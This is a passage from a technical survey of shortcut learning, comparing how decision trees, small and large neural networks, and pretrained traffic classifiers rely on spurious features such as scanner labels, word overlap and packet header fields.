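Making the tree deeper first improves accuracy in use a great deal, then reduces it slightly at depth 4. The drop comes from the 9% of patients for whom the first two signs agree and the third differs. The depth-3 tree follows the two signs that agree and is right for 90% of these patients. The depth-4 tree follows the scanner instead, which is right for 95% of them in training but only 50% in use. This change raises overall accuracy by 0.45 percentage points in training but lowers it by 3.6 in use.

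As with the twenty-patient table, a deep network that fits these columns as well as possible would make the same predictions as the largest tree. Here the tree that performs best in use is shallow, but the shallowest trees perform by far the worst. Ordinary held-out data would not reveal this pattern, because in-distribution accuracy is highest at depth 4. Even a tree with enough capacity to represent a robust rule may not learn it. A depth-3 tree can represent the majority vote, but training selects a different rule because it scores 98.1%, compared with 97.2% for the majority vote.

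The result also depends on how reliance is measured. Fisher and colleagues' ratio of scrambled to intact error is 10 at depth 1, 5.3 at depth 3 and 9.4 at depth 4. By that measure, the largest tree relies on the scanner almost as much as the smallest, although far fewer of its predictions depend on the scanner. Its ratio is high because it makes very few errors when the scanner column is intact.

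These results also depend on the shortcut's strength. If the scanner matched the diagnosis for only 85% of training patients, every tree would split first on a sign, and the scanner would not outweigh a majority of the signs in any tree. The depth-1 tree would score 90% in both settings. If the scanner matched the diagnosis for 99%, it would outweigh two signs by 99 to 81, so the depth-3 tree would also fall to 50% in use. Only the depth-4 tree would do better, scoring 86.4%. So a designer who doesn't know how strong the shortcut is can't know which depth is safest.

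### Shortcuts that stand in for missing features

The scanner in this example adds information about the diagnosis even to a model that has all three signs. A shortcut can also add nothing to a full model and become useful only after someone simplifies the model. Suppose a bone breaks exactly when a patient has fallen and has thin bones. A rule with both features is always right and doesn't need the scanner. If the hospital drops bone density to keep the rule short, and 80% of the fallen patients on scanner A have thin bones, against 20% of those on scanner B, the scanner becomes the best available substitute. A rule that predicts a break only for fallen patients on scanner A is right for 80% of fallen patients. At a hospital where half of the fallen patients on each scanner have thin bones, it is right for 50%.

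Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, proved a general result of this kind for rules that rank applicants, for example to a college. They assumed that an applicant's true merit depends on a set of features but not on which of two groups the applicant belongs to, and that one group is disadvantaged, meaning fewer of its members have the features that go with high merit. A simplified rule, such as a short decision tree, sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, then gives everyone in a cell the cell's average score.

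Knowing an applicant's group doesn't improve the full admissions rule, but this changes if the rule is simplified in any way that averages together people of different merit. Adding group membership to the simplified rule makes the admitted class better on average but admits fewer people from the disadvantaged group. For example, suppose a college stops reading essays. If the disadvantaged group has fewer strong essays because its schools have less money, group membership now helps predict how strong an applicant's essay is.

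The theorem shows that using group membership can improve the simplified rule, but not that a given learning algorithm will use it. Group membership is a shortcut only if its link to merit changes between training and use. Still, limiting a rule's length can itself make an irrelevant feature useful, which undermines the idea that short rules are safe because they have little room for such features.

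A small experiment on US census data shows a similar pattern. Rodriguez-Alvarez (2026), in *Fairness is Not Flat*, trained a model to predict income with a penalty that pushes weights to zero. The model dropped education and hours worked and relied almost entirely on one column, which recorded whether the person was a husband. It was easy to read but a poor model. However, this result comes from one penalty setting, and a weaker penalty would probably have kept more of the other columns.

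### Bias amplification in small and large networks

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, varied the capacity of image networks while controlling the strength of a shortcut. They took standard collections of small pictures and randomly labelled half of the object classes positive and half negative. They then inverted positive pictures at a rate of 1/2 − ε and negative ones at a rate of 1/2 + ε, and treated inverted and non-inverted pictures as two "groups". With ε = 0.3, 20% of positive pictures and 80% of negative ones were inverted, so a model that used only inversion would be right 80% of the time. Inversion was also easy to detect, as a network trained to recognise it was 96% accurate on CIFAR-100, the harder collection.

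*Bias amplification* compares how strongly the group goes with the label in a model's predictions and in the data. For each group a and label t, it starts from the difference

Δ = P(model predicts t | group a) − P(true label is t | group a)

The measure reverses the sign of these differences wherever the label is less common in the group than overall, then averages them over all groups and labels. In the example with ε = 0.3, 80% of the uninverted pictures are positive. A model that uses only inversion classifies all of them as positive, so its amplification is 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.20. A perfect classifier has an amplification of zero.

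Bias amplification differs from reliance. A model that ignores inversion and recognises 90% of objects correctly calls 74% of the uninverted pictures positive (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), so its amplification is −0.06. An imperfect model with zero amplification must therefore be using inversion to some extent. Hall and colleagues also tested on pictures with the same pattern of inversion as the training data, so their results do not show how much accuracy each network would lose if that pattern changed.

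The researchers trained ResNets on CIFAR-100, varying the depth from 8 to 110 layers, the width of the first layer from 4 to 64 channels, and the weight decay, a penalty on large weights that limits what a network can learn. In each case, bias amplification was lowest at an intermediate capacity and rose on both sides. The smallest or most heavily penalised networks could amplify the bias even more than the largest ones did.

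Hall and colleagues suggest an explanation for each arm of the V. A low-capacity network has to rely on features that are easy to extract, and inversion is easier to extract than an object's identity. A high-capacity network can extract both, and it uses the group to make its predictions more confident, which lowers its training loss. The four-feature trees behave similarly. The smallest can use only the scanner, and the largest adds the scanner to evidence that was already nearly sufficient.

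Tuning for accuracy did not find the bottom of the V, where amplification was lowest. Accuracy kept rising with depth and width, and the weight decay that gave the best accuracy (0.00019) was smaller than the one that minimised amplification (0.00052). The left arm of the V shows that reducing capacity can increase dependence on an easy cue. But even the smallest networks had eight layers, so this is evidence about small neural networks and does not directly measure trees or short rule lists.

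Later theory does not reproduce the left arm. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) analysed linear regression on random combinations of the inputs, with the number of combinations standing in for a network's size. They calculated that models with more parameters than training examples generally amplify bias and models with fewer generally dampen it. But they used a different measure, the gap in error between two groups under one shared model, divided by the gap when each group has its own model. Their main amplification analysis also contained no spurious correlation, so a small model had no shortcut to rely on, which probably explains why the left arm is missing.

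A network's built-in preference for simple functions can produce a similar pattern without any change in size. *Neural Redshift* (2024) studies what untrained networks compute, but one of its experiments trained two-layer networks on handwritten digits next to a band of coloured pixels. Changing the activation function and the scale of the initial weights made the networks favour simpler or more complex functions. The networks that favoured simple functions relied on the colour. Accuracy on the digit was highest at an intermediate level of complexity, where the network's preference best matched what the digits required.

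### Small models as shortcut detectors

Some researchers build on the idea that small models tend to rely on shortcuts. They train a small model to capture the shortcut, then train a larger model to succeed where the small one fails. Much of this work uses MultiNLI (MNLI), a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence "follows" from the first, "contradicts" it, or does "neither". Pairs that share many words often have the label "follows", so word overlap is a shortcut. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced HANS, a shifted test in which the two sentences always overlap heavily but the second follows from the first only half the time. For instance, "the nurse thanked the lawyer" has the same words as "the lawyer thanked the nurse" but does not follow from it.

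Early methods required people to identify the shortcut first. For HANS, *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) built a linear model from hand-made measures of word overlap and trained the main model alongside it. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) replaced the hand-built model with TinyBERT, a language model with about 4 million parameters, and trained it on the same data as the main model, BERT-base, which has 110 million.

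Their method, a *product of experts*, adds the two models' scores for each answer. If w is the small model's score for the correct answer in a two-way choice and m is the main model's, the combined probability of that answer is

σ(w + m) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w + m))

The researchers train TinyBERT first and freeze it, then train only the main model to improve the combined prediction. The strength of the main model's training signal on each example is 1 − σ(w + m), where w is TinyBERT's score for the correct answer and m is the main model's. If the main model favors neither answer (m = 0), the signal is 0.05 when TinyBERT strongly favors the correct answer (w = 3), 0.50 when it favors neither (w = 0), and 0.95 when it strongly favors the wrong one (w = −3). The main model therefore learns mostly from the examples TinyBERT gets wrong. After training, the main model is used without TinyBERT.

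| Model | MNLI | HANS, second sentence follows | HANS, second sentence does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT, ordinary training | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| BERT-base, ordinary training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| BERT-base, product of experts | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| BERT-base, product of experts plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% |

The first two rows are strong evidence that a small model can depend on a shortcut more than a large one trained on the same data. When the two sentences had overlapping words, TinyBERT almost always answered "follows". BERT-base usually did the same, but it avoided that answer in about a quarter of the cases where it was wrong. Sanh and colleagues also sorted 1,000 training examples on which TinyBERT was confidently wrong. In 43% of them, it had answered "contradicts" and the second sentence contained a negation such as "not". In another 43%,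 it had answered "follows" and the sentences overlapped heavily. TinyBERT had learned both of these well-known shortcuts without guidance.

These errors cannot show what TinyBERT does when it is right, and other experiments suggest that small models learn more than shortcuts. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, initially used the same training order, with a small model trained alone and then frozen. The main model always performed poorly, sometimes close to chance. They concluded that the small models had probably learned valid ways of doing the task, which the main model then avoided. They had chosen small models that did well alone, such as one for animal recognition that was about 81% accurate across six classes.

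Sanh and colleagues saw the same problem when they enlarged their detector. When the detector was a small model with 41 million parameters, the main model learned to avoid the right answer as well as the shortcut. It scored 97% on the HANS pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first, but only 3% on the pairs where it does. On MNLI it scored 28%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

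Clark and colleagues addressed this by training both models together. Their loss is the error of the combined prediction plus 0.2 times the error of the small model alone, which encourages the small model to learn the simple patterns. To discourage the two models from learning the same pattern, they also designed the training so that, given the correct label, neither model's output should help predict the other's. For MNLI, the small model treated sentences largely as unordered collections of words. BERT-base improved from 61.0% to 64.4% on HANS overall and fell from 84.3% to 83.3% on ordinary MNLI data.

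Clark and colleagues' experiment on questions about pictures shows that even a very simple pattern can be partly valid. In the training data, "white" was the most common answer to questions beginning "What color is", while in the shifted test it was "black". It is still sensible for a model to expect a colour, even though preferring "white" is a shortcut. They therefore let the small model rule out answers to which it gave almost no probability, and left the final choice to the large one. This raised accuracy on the shifted test from 66.1% to 68.4%. The large model with ordinary training scored 57.7%.

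More recent methods often still assume that a weak model captures mainly the shortcut, so they weaken the model that detects it. *DBR* (2025) trains a one-layer network on 1,000 to 3,000 examples and reports that the network reaches high in-distribution accuracy from a few words. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) uses a detector as large as the main model but trains it for only one pass through the data, on the assumption that networks learn shortcuts first. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) notes that the success of such methods depends heavily on how strongly the detector captures the shortcut.

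*Complexity Matters* (2024) tested the idea of early learning more directly by controlling how complex the shortcut was relative to the core feature. The networks did not always learn the two in separate phases, so a briefly trained detector may already have learned some of the core feature. The networks also kept the shortcut after fully learning the core feature, so longer training does not necessarily remove it.

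A simple detector can also wrongly flag a core feature as a shortcut. Rodriguez-Alvarez fitted a logistic regression to the census data and flagged any column whose weight was more than twice the average. This flagged capital gains, which had a weight of 23.6 against a threshold of 8.7. But investment profits are arguably a legitimate sign of a high income. The detector had found an easy and powerful predictor, but we can't tell whether such a predictor is a shortcut without knowing how people will use the model.

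Large models still benefit from explicit measures against shortcuts. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studied reward models, which score AI outputs during training, that judge text together with images. The model with 8 billion parameters was more accurate overall than those with 2 or 4 billion, but all three did badly on a hard shifted test. Giving less weight to examples solvable from the text alone raised average accuracy under shifts by 6.4 percentage points for the smallest model, 6.8 for the middle one and 10.4 for the largest. The largest model may have gained the most because it had more capacity to use the core evidence once the shortcut helped less in training.

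### When the core feature is the easier one

Hall and colleagues' explanation of the left arm assumes that the group is easier to recognise than the class. They tested this by swapping the two, so that the label recorded whether a picture was inverted and the object in it became the misleading group. Early in training, when the network had originally amplified the bias most, it now dampened the bias because the easy feature was the correct one.

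They also varied the difficulty gradually by blending two pictures:

I = η × group picture + (1 − η) × class picture

At low η, the class picture was clearer and the networks reduced the bias. Once η passed 0.5, the group picture was clearer, and amplification rose steadily and became positive. Real photographs show a similar pattern. *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022) measured how much image models exaggerate links between a person's group and the other contents of a picture. Amplification increased with the size of the person in the photograph, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.94 on two versions of the measure.

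Other studies have reached the same condition by watching networks train. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) found that spurious features were harmful when they were easier to learn than the core features and benign when they were harder. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified network. Early in training, the network learns the shortcut faster if

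βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

where βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the shortcut and core features in the input and α is the share of training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. If it agrees in 95% of cases, it needs to be only about 11% stronger than the core feature to come first. If it agrees in 60%, it has to be more than five times as strong.

That theorem concerns learning speed, while a small tree is limited by what it can represent. Whether the tree uses the shortcut depends on how the best rule of a given size that uses it compares with the best one that does not. With one test, the scanner gives 95% and the best sign gives 90%, so the tree uses the scanner. In the hospital with two rooms, the fracture line is the better single test, so the tree uses that instead of the shortcut.

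Together, the two mechanisms imply that low capacity makes a model rely less on shortcuts that are harder to represent than the core features, and more on shortcuts that are easier to represent. How hard a shortcut is to represent depends on the data as well as the model. For example, the scanner is easier to represent when the data has a column for it than when it only leaves traces in the pixels.

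## What happens when trees and deep networks classify the same network traffic?

Internet traffic is a useful test case because many of its likely shortcuts are named fields at known positions in the data. A tree can test such a field as directly as it can test the scanner column in the hospital examples, and a deep network can read the same bytes. Researchers can also hide or change one field at a time. In these experiments, trees and networks both depend heavily on shortcuts, and which model's performance drops more varies with the field, the dataset and the kind of test.

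The task is to identify which app, website or type of malware produced some traffic. Encryption hides most of the content, so a classifier has to use what remains visible, such as packet sizes and the delivery information attached to each packet.

### Packet fields that identify a recording

Computers send data in packets. Each packet has headers, which contain delivery information, and usually a payload, which contains the content. A *flow* is the series of packets that two programs exchange over one connection.

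For many public datasets, researchers run one app or visit one website at a time, record the packets and give them all the same label. Any field that identifies the recording therefore predicts the label, even if it has nothing to do with how the app or website works.

| Field | Purpose | How it can identify a recording |
|---|---|---|
| IP addresses | Direct packets to the right computer | The same server or test phone may appear with only one app |
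| Ports | Direct packets to the right program on that computer | They stay the same throughout a flow |
| TCP sequence and acknowledgement numbers | Track which bytes have arrived | They start at random values and rise gradually, so packets in one flow have similar numbers |
| TCP timestamps | Measure how long a reply takes | They count up from when a device started, so packets from one recording have similar values |
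| Checksums | Detect corrupted data | They depend on other fields, so successive packets in a flow can have similar values |

TCP, a protocol that delivers data reliably and in order, numbers every byte it sends. Each flow starts at a random number between 0 and about 4.3 billion. If a flow starts at 3,000,000,000 and transfers a megabyte, its last packet has a number near 3,001,000,000. Few other flows will fall in that range, so a model trained on some packets from this flow can recognise the rest without learning anything about the app.

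In *SoK*, Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) explain when each field is a risk. Sequence numbers are mainly a problem when packets from one flow appear in both the training and the test data. Timestamps can also link separate flows if researchers recorded each app in a single sitting, and addresses can link any flows that involve the same server or device. The server name is another risk. A browser often sends it unencrypted at the start of a connection, although newer encryption can hide it. Some datasets use that name to assign the labels, so a model can get the label directly from the name.

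BiasSeeker, the method that *Bias in the Shadows* introduces, looks for suspect fields before anyone trains a classifier. It scores each field X by its *adjusted mutual information* with the label Y:

AMI = (I − E[I]) / (max(H(X), H(Y)) − E[I])

Here I is the information gain from splitting the data on every value of the field, E[I] is the average gain after randomly shuffling the labels, and H is entropy. Subtracting E[I] corrects the bias towards fields with many distinct values. For example, the patient number in the twenty-patient table has a gain of 1 bit, but it would have the same gain with shuffled labels, so its AMI is 0.

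An analyst then sorts the highest-scoring fields into three types:

- Data-leakage identifiers, such as addresses, ports and server names, can reveal the label directly.
- Relative artefacts, such as sequence numbers and timestamps, have starting values that depend on the session. The differences between packets can still be meaningful. For example, the difference between two sequence numbers reflects the length of a packet.
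- Task-agnostic fields, such as the TCP window size (how much data a computer is ready to receive), depend on the device or the network.

The researchers checked the window size by comparing recordings of the same apps on a fast, stable connection and a slow, unreliable one. The window size changed far more between the two connections than packet length did (2.36 against 0.05 on a standard measure of the difference between two distributions).

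BiasSeeker examines one field at a time, so it would miss a shortcut like the one in the earlier hospital example, where room and shift predict the label only in combination. A person also has to decide whether a strong predictor is a shortcut. For example, an address may be a good feature in a factory whose network never changes.

Encrypted content does not seem to give models an alternative to shortcut features. Wickramasinghe and colleagues trained two pretrained networks, ET-BERT and YaTC, to distinguish ten websites using only encrypted payloads. ET-BERT scored 9% to 14%, about the same as guessing. YaTC scored 22% to 38%. But it did better in every setting when they replaced all the encrypted bytes with one constant value, which left only the payload's length to learn from.

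### The same bytes for a tree and a network

*Bias in the Shadows* also contains the most direct comparison, between a single decision tree and NetMamba, a deep network pretrained on other, unlabeled traffic. For each flow, both models received 80 bytes of headers and 240 bytes of payload from each of the first five packets. The researchers used six datasets, put each flow in only one of the training, validation and test sets, and averaged three runs. They then hid one group of fields at a time.

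The table gives the accuracy with all fields and the change in percentage points after the researchers set a group of fields to zero. Each cell lists the network's result first and the tree's second.

| Dataset | All fields | No addresses or ports | No sequence or acknowledgement numbers | No timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 (apps) | 94.7% / 89.4% | −2.6 / −1.5 | −1.1 / −0.1 | −1.4 / −1.1 |
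| CSTNET-TLS1.3 (websites) | 98.9% / 97.0% | −1.6 / −1.4 | −0.6 / −0.3 | −0.5 / −0.8 |
| ISCXVPN2016 (VPN traffic) | 88.5% / 91.3% | −5.3 / −5.4 | −0.1 / −0.4 | −1.4 / −3.6 |
| SurfsharkVPN (apps over a VPN) | 96.2% / 96.6% | −2.1 / −0.8 | −10.5 / −1.4 | −0.3 / −1.9 |
| USTC-TFC2016 (malware and ordinary apps) | 98.0% / 98.1% | −1.4 / −1.6 | +0.7 / +0.3 | +0.4 / +0.1 |
| Ransomware (malware families) | 39.1% / 38.1% | −10.3 / −10.9 | +2.3 / +0.6 | +1.7 / −3.2 |

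Hiding addresses and ports lowered accuracy by similar amounts, an average of 3.9 points for the network and 3.6 for the tree. Hiding timestamps lowered the tree's accuracy more, by an average of 1.7 points against 0.3 for the network. Hiding sequence and acknowledgement numbers lowered the network's average accuracy more, but only because of SurfsharkVPN, where the network fell from 96.2% to 85.7% and the tree from 96.6% to 95.2%. Across the other five datasets, neither model lost accuracy on average.

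The SurfsharkVPN test set had only about 150 flows per run, so the network's 10.5-point drop amounts to about 16 flows. But the result was similar when the researchers gave each flow a new random starting number, keeping the differences between packets, instead of zeroing the numbers. The network lost 10.9 points and the tree lost 1.1. Those inputs looked like ordinary traffic, so unfamiliar zeros can't explain this loss. The starting numbers apparently helped the network identify the app, even though the test flows were separate from the training flows.

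These drops mean different things depending on whether the researchers retrained the models after hiding each field. *Bias in the Shadows* mentions fine-tuning in connection with these tests but doesn't explicitly say that each condition had a newly trained model. The small losses suggest that each did. If a fixed tree had relied on tests of the address, setting every address to zero would have sent all the flows down the same branch at each of those tests, and accuracy would probably have fallen further.

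When the models are retrained, the drops measure how well other fields can replace the hidden one. The original tree may therefore have relied on sequence numbers, with the retrained tree finding a substitute that the network did not. Tests with and without retraining can give very different results. Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, ran both on a version of ET-BERT that could tell 120 websites apart with 97.4% accuracy. When they randomised the sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps only in the test data, accuracy fell to 19.5%. When they also removed this information from the training data and retrained the network, accuracy was 52.2%.

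The comparison in *Bias in the Shadows* therefore does not show that either model relies less on shortcuts. It also does not show which would do better on a new network, because the test flows came from the same recordings as the training flows. Another problem is that most sessions in two of the datasets were unencrypted (98.9% in ISCXVPN2016 and 94.7% in USTC-TFC2016, according to Wickramasinghe and colleagues). NetMamba's pretraining data also included both datasets.

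Wickramasinghe and colleagues ran 348 experiments that hid parts of the traffic data, and reported retraining the model each time. They tested ET-BERT and YaTC on two datasets of modern encrypted traffic, each covering ten websites, and tried twelve ways of dividing the traffic into inputs. Randomising addresses and ports cut ET-BERT's average accuracy from 96% to 51% and YaTC's from 90% to 62%. In one setting, ET-BERT fell from 96% to 10%, which is no better than guessing.

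Session fields mattered less once the addresses and ports were gone. Where one session could supply several examples, also randomising packet identification numbers, checksums, and sequence and acknowledgement numbers lowered average accuracy by 6 points for ET-BERT and 5 for YaTC. Randomising timestamps and window sizes instead lowered it by 6 and 4 points. These experiments are strong evidence that deep networks use such shortcuts, but they can't show whether a tree would use them less because they didn't include one.

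### Packets from the same flow in training and test data

Zhao and colleagues compared six pretrained networks with simpler models, mostly on the task of identifying an app or website from one packet. They divided the data in two ways. A *per-packet split* assigns packets to the training or test set at random, so packets from the same flow usually end up in both. A *per-flow split* puts all of a flow's packets in the same set. Earlier studies of single packets had used per-packet splits, which let a model match test packets to training packets by their sequence numbers or timestamps.

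Each network has an encoder, which turns a packet into a list of numbers, and a small classifier that makes the prediction. The researchers also trained each network both with the encoder *frozen*, so that training adjusted only the classifier, and with it *unfrozen*, so that training adjusted the whole network. The frozen results show how useful the pretraining was. The table gives accuracy on the 120-website task.

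| Network | Per-packet, frozen | Per-packet, unfrozen | Per-flow, frozen | Per-flow, unfrozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 17.5% | 97.4% | 10.9% | 28.0% |
| YaTC | 26.8% | 98.2% | 15.5% | 36.6% |
| NetMamba | 13.5% | 97.4% | 8.8% | 40.7% |
| TrafficFormer | 53.3% | 86.0% | 29.7% | 43.7% |
| netFound | 10.8% | 71.0% | 1.9% | 39.9% |
| Pcap-Encoder | 85.7% | 88.6% | 71.0% | 77.3% |

ET-BERT, YaTC and NetMamba scored high only with both an unfrozen encoder and a per-packet split. ET-BERT scored almost as well (97.1%) when the researchers replaced its pretrained weights with random ones, so pretraining contributed almost nothing to its high score. The researchers also balanced the classes in the per-flow training set by discarding examples of the common classes, which may explain some of the drop under that split.

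Zhao and colleagues' own model, Pcap-Encoder, held up much better. It was pretrained to answer questions about packet headers, such as "What is the destination IP address of the packet?" It also had access to addresses, unlike the other five networks.

The simpler models were a random forest, a small neural network, and two kinds of boosted trees (XGBoost and LightGBM), which add together the outputs of many trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Their inputs were header fields chosen by networking experts. These included addresses, ports, sequence and acknowledgement numbers, timestamps, checksums and window sizes, so the models had access to nearly every suspect field.

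Like the deep networks, the random forest used these fields to recognise individual flows when the split allowed it. Under the per-packet split it was 98.9% accurate, and parts of the IP addresses were among its most important features. When the researchers removed the addresses and retrained it, it was still 92.6% accurate, and sequence and acknowledgement numbers became important instead.

The next table shows results under the per-flow split, measured in *macro-F1*, which runs from 0 to 100. F1 combines the share of a class's cases that the model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all classes, weighted equally.

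| Model | 120 websites, with addresses | 120 websites, without | 16 apps, with addresses | 16 apps, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 78.0 | 39.4 | 81.1 | 72.4 |
| XGBoost | 82.0 | 41.3 | 82.1 | 73.2 |
| LightGBM | 82.4 | 40.6 | 82.6 | 74.5 |
| Small neural network | 68.8 | 30.5 | 65.1 | 52.5 |
| Pcap-Encoder, frozen | 63.7 | 13.0 | 71.0 | 52.5 |

On the website task, the best of the other five networks was an unfrozen TrafficFormer, with a macro-F1 of 38.9. The tree ensembles scored about twice as high with addresses, but led by only 0.5 to 2.4 points without them. On the app task, the best of the five was ET-BERT with 69.7, and the ensembles led it by 3 to 5 points without addresses. Even without addresses, the comparison was not quite equal, because the ensembles still had the port numbers. Most of the ensembles' apparent advantage on websites therefore came from the addresses,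 which the networks did not have and which may themselves be a shortcut.

The tree ensembles' scores fell less than the neural networks' when the addresses were removed. On the website task, the forest's score fell by about half, the small network's by 56% and Pcap-Encoder's by 80%. All the models were retrained without the addresses, so this suggests that the trees were better at using the remaining fields. It does not show that they had relied less on the addresses when they had them.

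A more recent network reverses the ranking. In *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) hid addresses and ports from all models and kept flows separate. Their network, AlignTraffic, has about 396 million parameters and combines two encoders that read traffic byte by byte. They compared it with the best of a random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM, whose inputs included the usual header fields and details of the encryption protocol.

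| Task | Best tree ensemble, macro-F1 | AlignTraffic, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CSTNET (websites), first five packets | 58.5 | 89.2 |
| ISCX-Direct (apps), first five packets | 69.1 | 83.9 |
| ISCX-Direct, one packet | 68.4 | 74.3 |
| ISCX-VPN (apps over a VPN), one packet | 59.4 | 83.4 |
| CSTNET, one packet | 63.7 | 25.0 |

The two CSTNET results differ so much because the first packet in each flow can contain part of the server's reply when it sets up encryption, and some of that reply is readable. Shuffling the first packet's payload cut AlignTraffic's accuracy from 90.4% to 61.1%, while shuffling the payloads of the other four packets cut it only to 89.0%. Most single packets do not contain this reply, so the experts' header fields were more useful for classifying them.

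Liu and colleagues also restored the identifiers they had hidden, which raised ET-BERT's macro-F1 on CSTNET flows from 60.0 to 85.2 and YaTC's from 74.4 to 92.9. A comparison that gives these identifiers to only some models can therefore favour either trees or deep networks by a wide margin.

AlignTraffic's lead is good evidence that a deep network can extract information from traffic that tree ensembles miss. It is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because hiding addresses and ports leaves other suspect fields, such as timestamps, visible, and because the public test sets came from the same collections as the training data. At least some of what AlignTraffic learned does work in a new place. In a separate test on private data, it trained on one region and then scored 96.1 in Beijing and 88.7 in Xi'an, compared with 95.4 and 84.0 for an existing industrial classifier.

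### Identical flows and the nearest neighbour

If many flows are identical, a classifier can score well by memorising them, even under a per-flow split. Jerabek, Luxemburk and colleagues (2025), in *When Simple Model Just Works*, tested one of the simplest possible classifiers, which stores all the training flows and gives a new flow the label of the most similar one. It compares flows only by the sizes, directions and timing of their first few packets with a payload, so it cannot use addresses or sequence numbers.

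They compared this *nearest-neighbour* classifier with the best published model they could find for each of 15 tasks. The table shows some of the results. The scores are macro-F1 or a similar F1 score for the two mobile-app datasets and accuracy for the rest.

| Dataset | Nearest neighbour | Best published model |
|---|---|---|
| UTMOBILENET21 (mobile apps) | 84.1 | 81.9 |
| MIRAGE19 (mobile apps) | 80.8 | 80.1 |
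| UNSW-NB15 (network attacks) | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| UCDAVIS19, scripted traffic | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| UCDAVIS19, human traffic | 71.1% | 80.5% |
| CESNET-TLS22, following week | 92.3% | 97.2% |
| CESNET-QUIC22, following three weeks | 72.9% | 80.9% |

The explanation is that apps repeatedly send many of the same requests, which produce the same sequence of packet sizes and directions. Removing duplicates would shrink half of the datasets to less than half their size. When researchers split such data at random, many test flows have an exact copy in the training set, so a classifier only needs to look up their labels. In *Lightweight Traffic Classification* (Pesek, Luxemburk and Hynek, 2025), a nearest-neighbour classifier likewise matched or beat recent deep models on eight datasets, even with only 10% of the training data.

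Duplicates also limit how accurate any model can be. If ten flows have identical inputs but seven come from one app and three from another, no classifier can get more than seven right. When a simple model and a complex one both score close to this limit, the test can't show which has learned more.

Apps also repeat themselves in real use, so the repetition is only partly a fault in the data. But because of it, a simple model's good score on these benchmarks is not evidence of robustness.

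The nearest-neighbour classifier fell further behind in some of the harder tests. It trailed by 4.9 and 8.0 points on the two CESNET datasets, where the test flows came from later weeks. On UCDAVIS19 it scored 27 points lower on human traffic than on scripted traffic, while the best published model scored 18 points lower. The human test had only 83 flows, so the gap between the two models there is about eight flows.

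### A different time and place

Most of the team behind *The Sweet Danger of Sugar* later ran shifted tests on a random forest and two neural networks. Zhao, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *ShortcutCatcher*, also describe a method for removing shortcuts automatically. Besides the training data, it needs a smaller labelled *verification set* that reflects the conditions in which people will use the model. It works as follows:

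1. Train a model and measure its score on the verification set.
2. Rank the features by their importance to the model and select the top five.
3. Remove each of the five in turn, train a new model without it, and measure the new model's score on the verification set.
4. Permanently delete the feature whose removal gives the best score.
5. Repeat the process with the remaining features, and keep the version that scored highest on the verification set.

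The method uses a third dataset, the check set, only for the final score. In the twenty-patient example, the scanner would be the most important feature. If the verification set came from a hospital where the scanner was uninformative, deleting the scanner feature would raise accuracy on that set from 50% to 80%, so the method would remove it.

Standard feature selection usually removes features that a model hardly uses. ShortcutCatcher instead searches the features the model uses most for the one that most harms its performance in new conditions. The study behind Trustee, a tool that imitates traffic classifiers with decision trees, had already noted that timestamps can be a shortcut in VPN traffic. But people had to inspect Trustee's results and decide what to remove.

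The researchers used four datasets, with six types of service, 27 apps, 25 apps and 120 websites respectively. They trained on earlier recordings and tested on later ones. To imitate a different network, they also replaced the IP addresses in the later recordings, shifted the timestamps by random amounts and recalculated the checksums. The table shows the random forest's macro-F1 before any features were removed.

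| Dataset | Held-out part of the training recordings | Later recordings | Later recordings with altered fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN (services) | 53.9 | 22.7 | 11.4 |
| App-Time (apps a month later) | 66.5 | 54.7 | 17.3 |
| App-Ver (new versions of apps) | 70.5 | 58.7 | 16.6 |
| TLS-120 (websites) | 61.4 | 59.4 | 9.5 |

The last two columns use the same flows and the same trained forest, so the whole difference between them comes from the altered fields, as in an occlusion test without retraining. On three of the datasets, a change of time alone lowered the score by a limited amount, while altering the fields removed most of what remained. A random forest can evidently rely very heavily on shortcuts.

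The VPN data contained a stronger time shortcut. When the researchers divided the training recordings at random instead of by time, the forest scored 88.0 on the held-out part and 11.0 on later recordings. Removing features with ShortcutCatcher raised the score on later recordings to 43.7.

The next table compares the forest with a two-layer neural network and TabICL, a larger neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables. The new conditions combine the later recordings with the altered fields. TabICL has no result for TLS-120 because it did not converge.

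| Dataset | Model | Original recordings | New time and place | New time and place, after feature removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPN | Random forest | 53.9 | 11.4 | 36.4 |
| VPN | Two-layer network | 53.2 | 21.2 | 21.1 |
| VPN | TabICL | 58.9 | 4.9 | 26.5 |
| App-Time | Random forest | 66.5 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| App-Time | Two-layer network | 64.7 | 8.3 | 22.1 |
| App-Time | TabICL | 63.6 | 6.3 | 30.3 |
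| App-Ver | Random forest | 70.5 | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| App-Ver | Two-layer network | 67.9 | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| App-Ver | TabICL | 67.3 | 16.0 | 27.2 |
| TLS-120 | Random forest | 61.4 | 9.5 | 20.5 |
| TLS-120 | Two-layer network | 57.0 | 2.6 | 15.8 |

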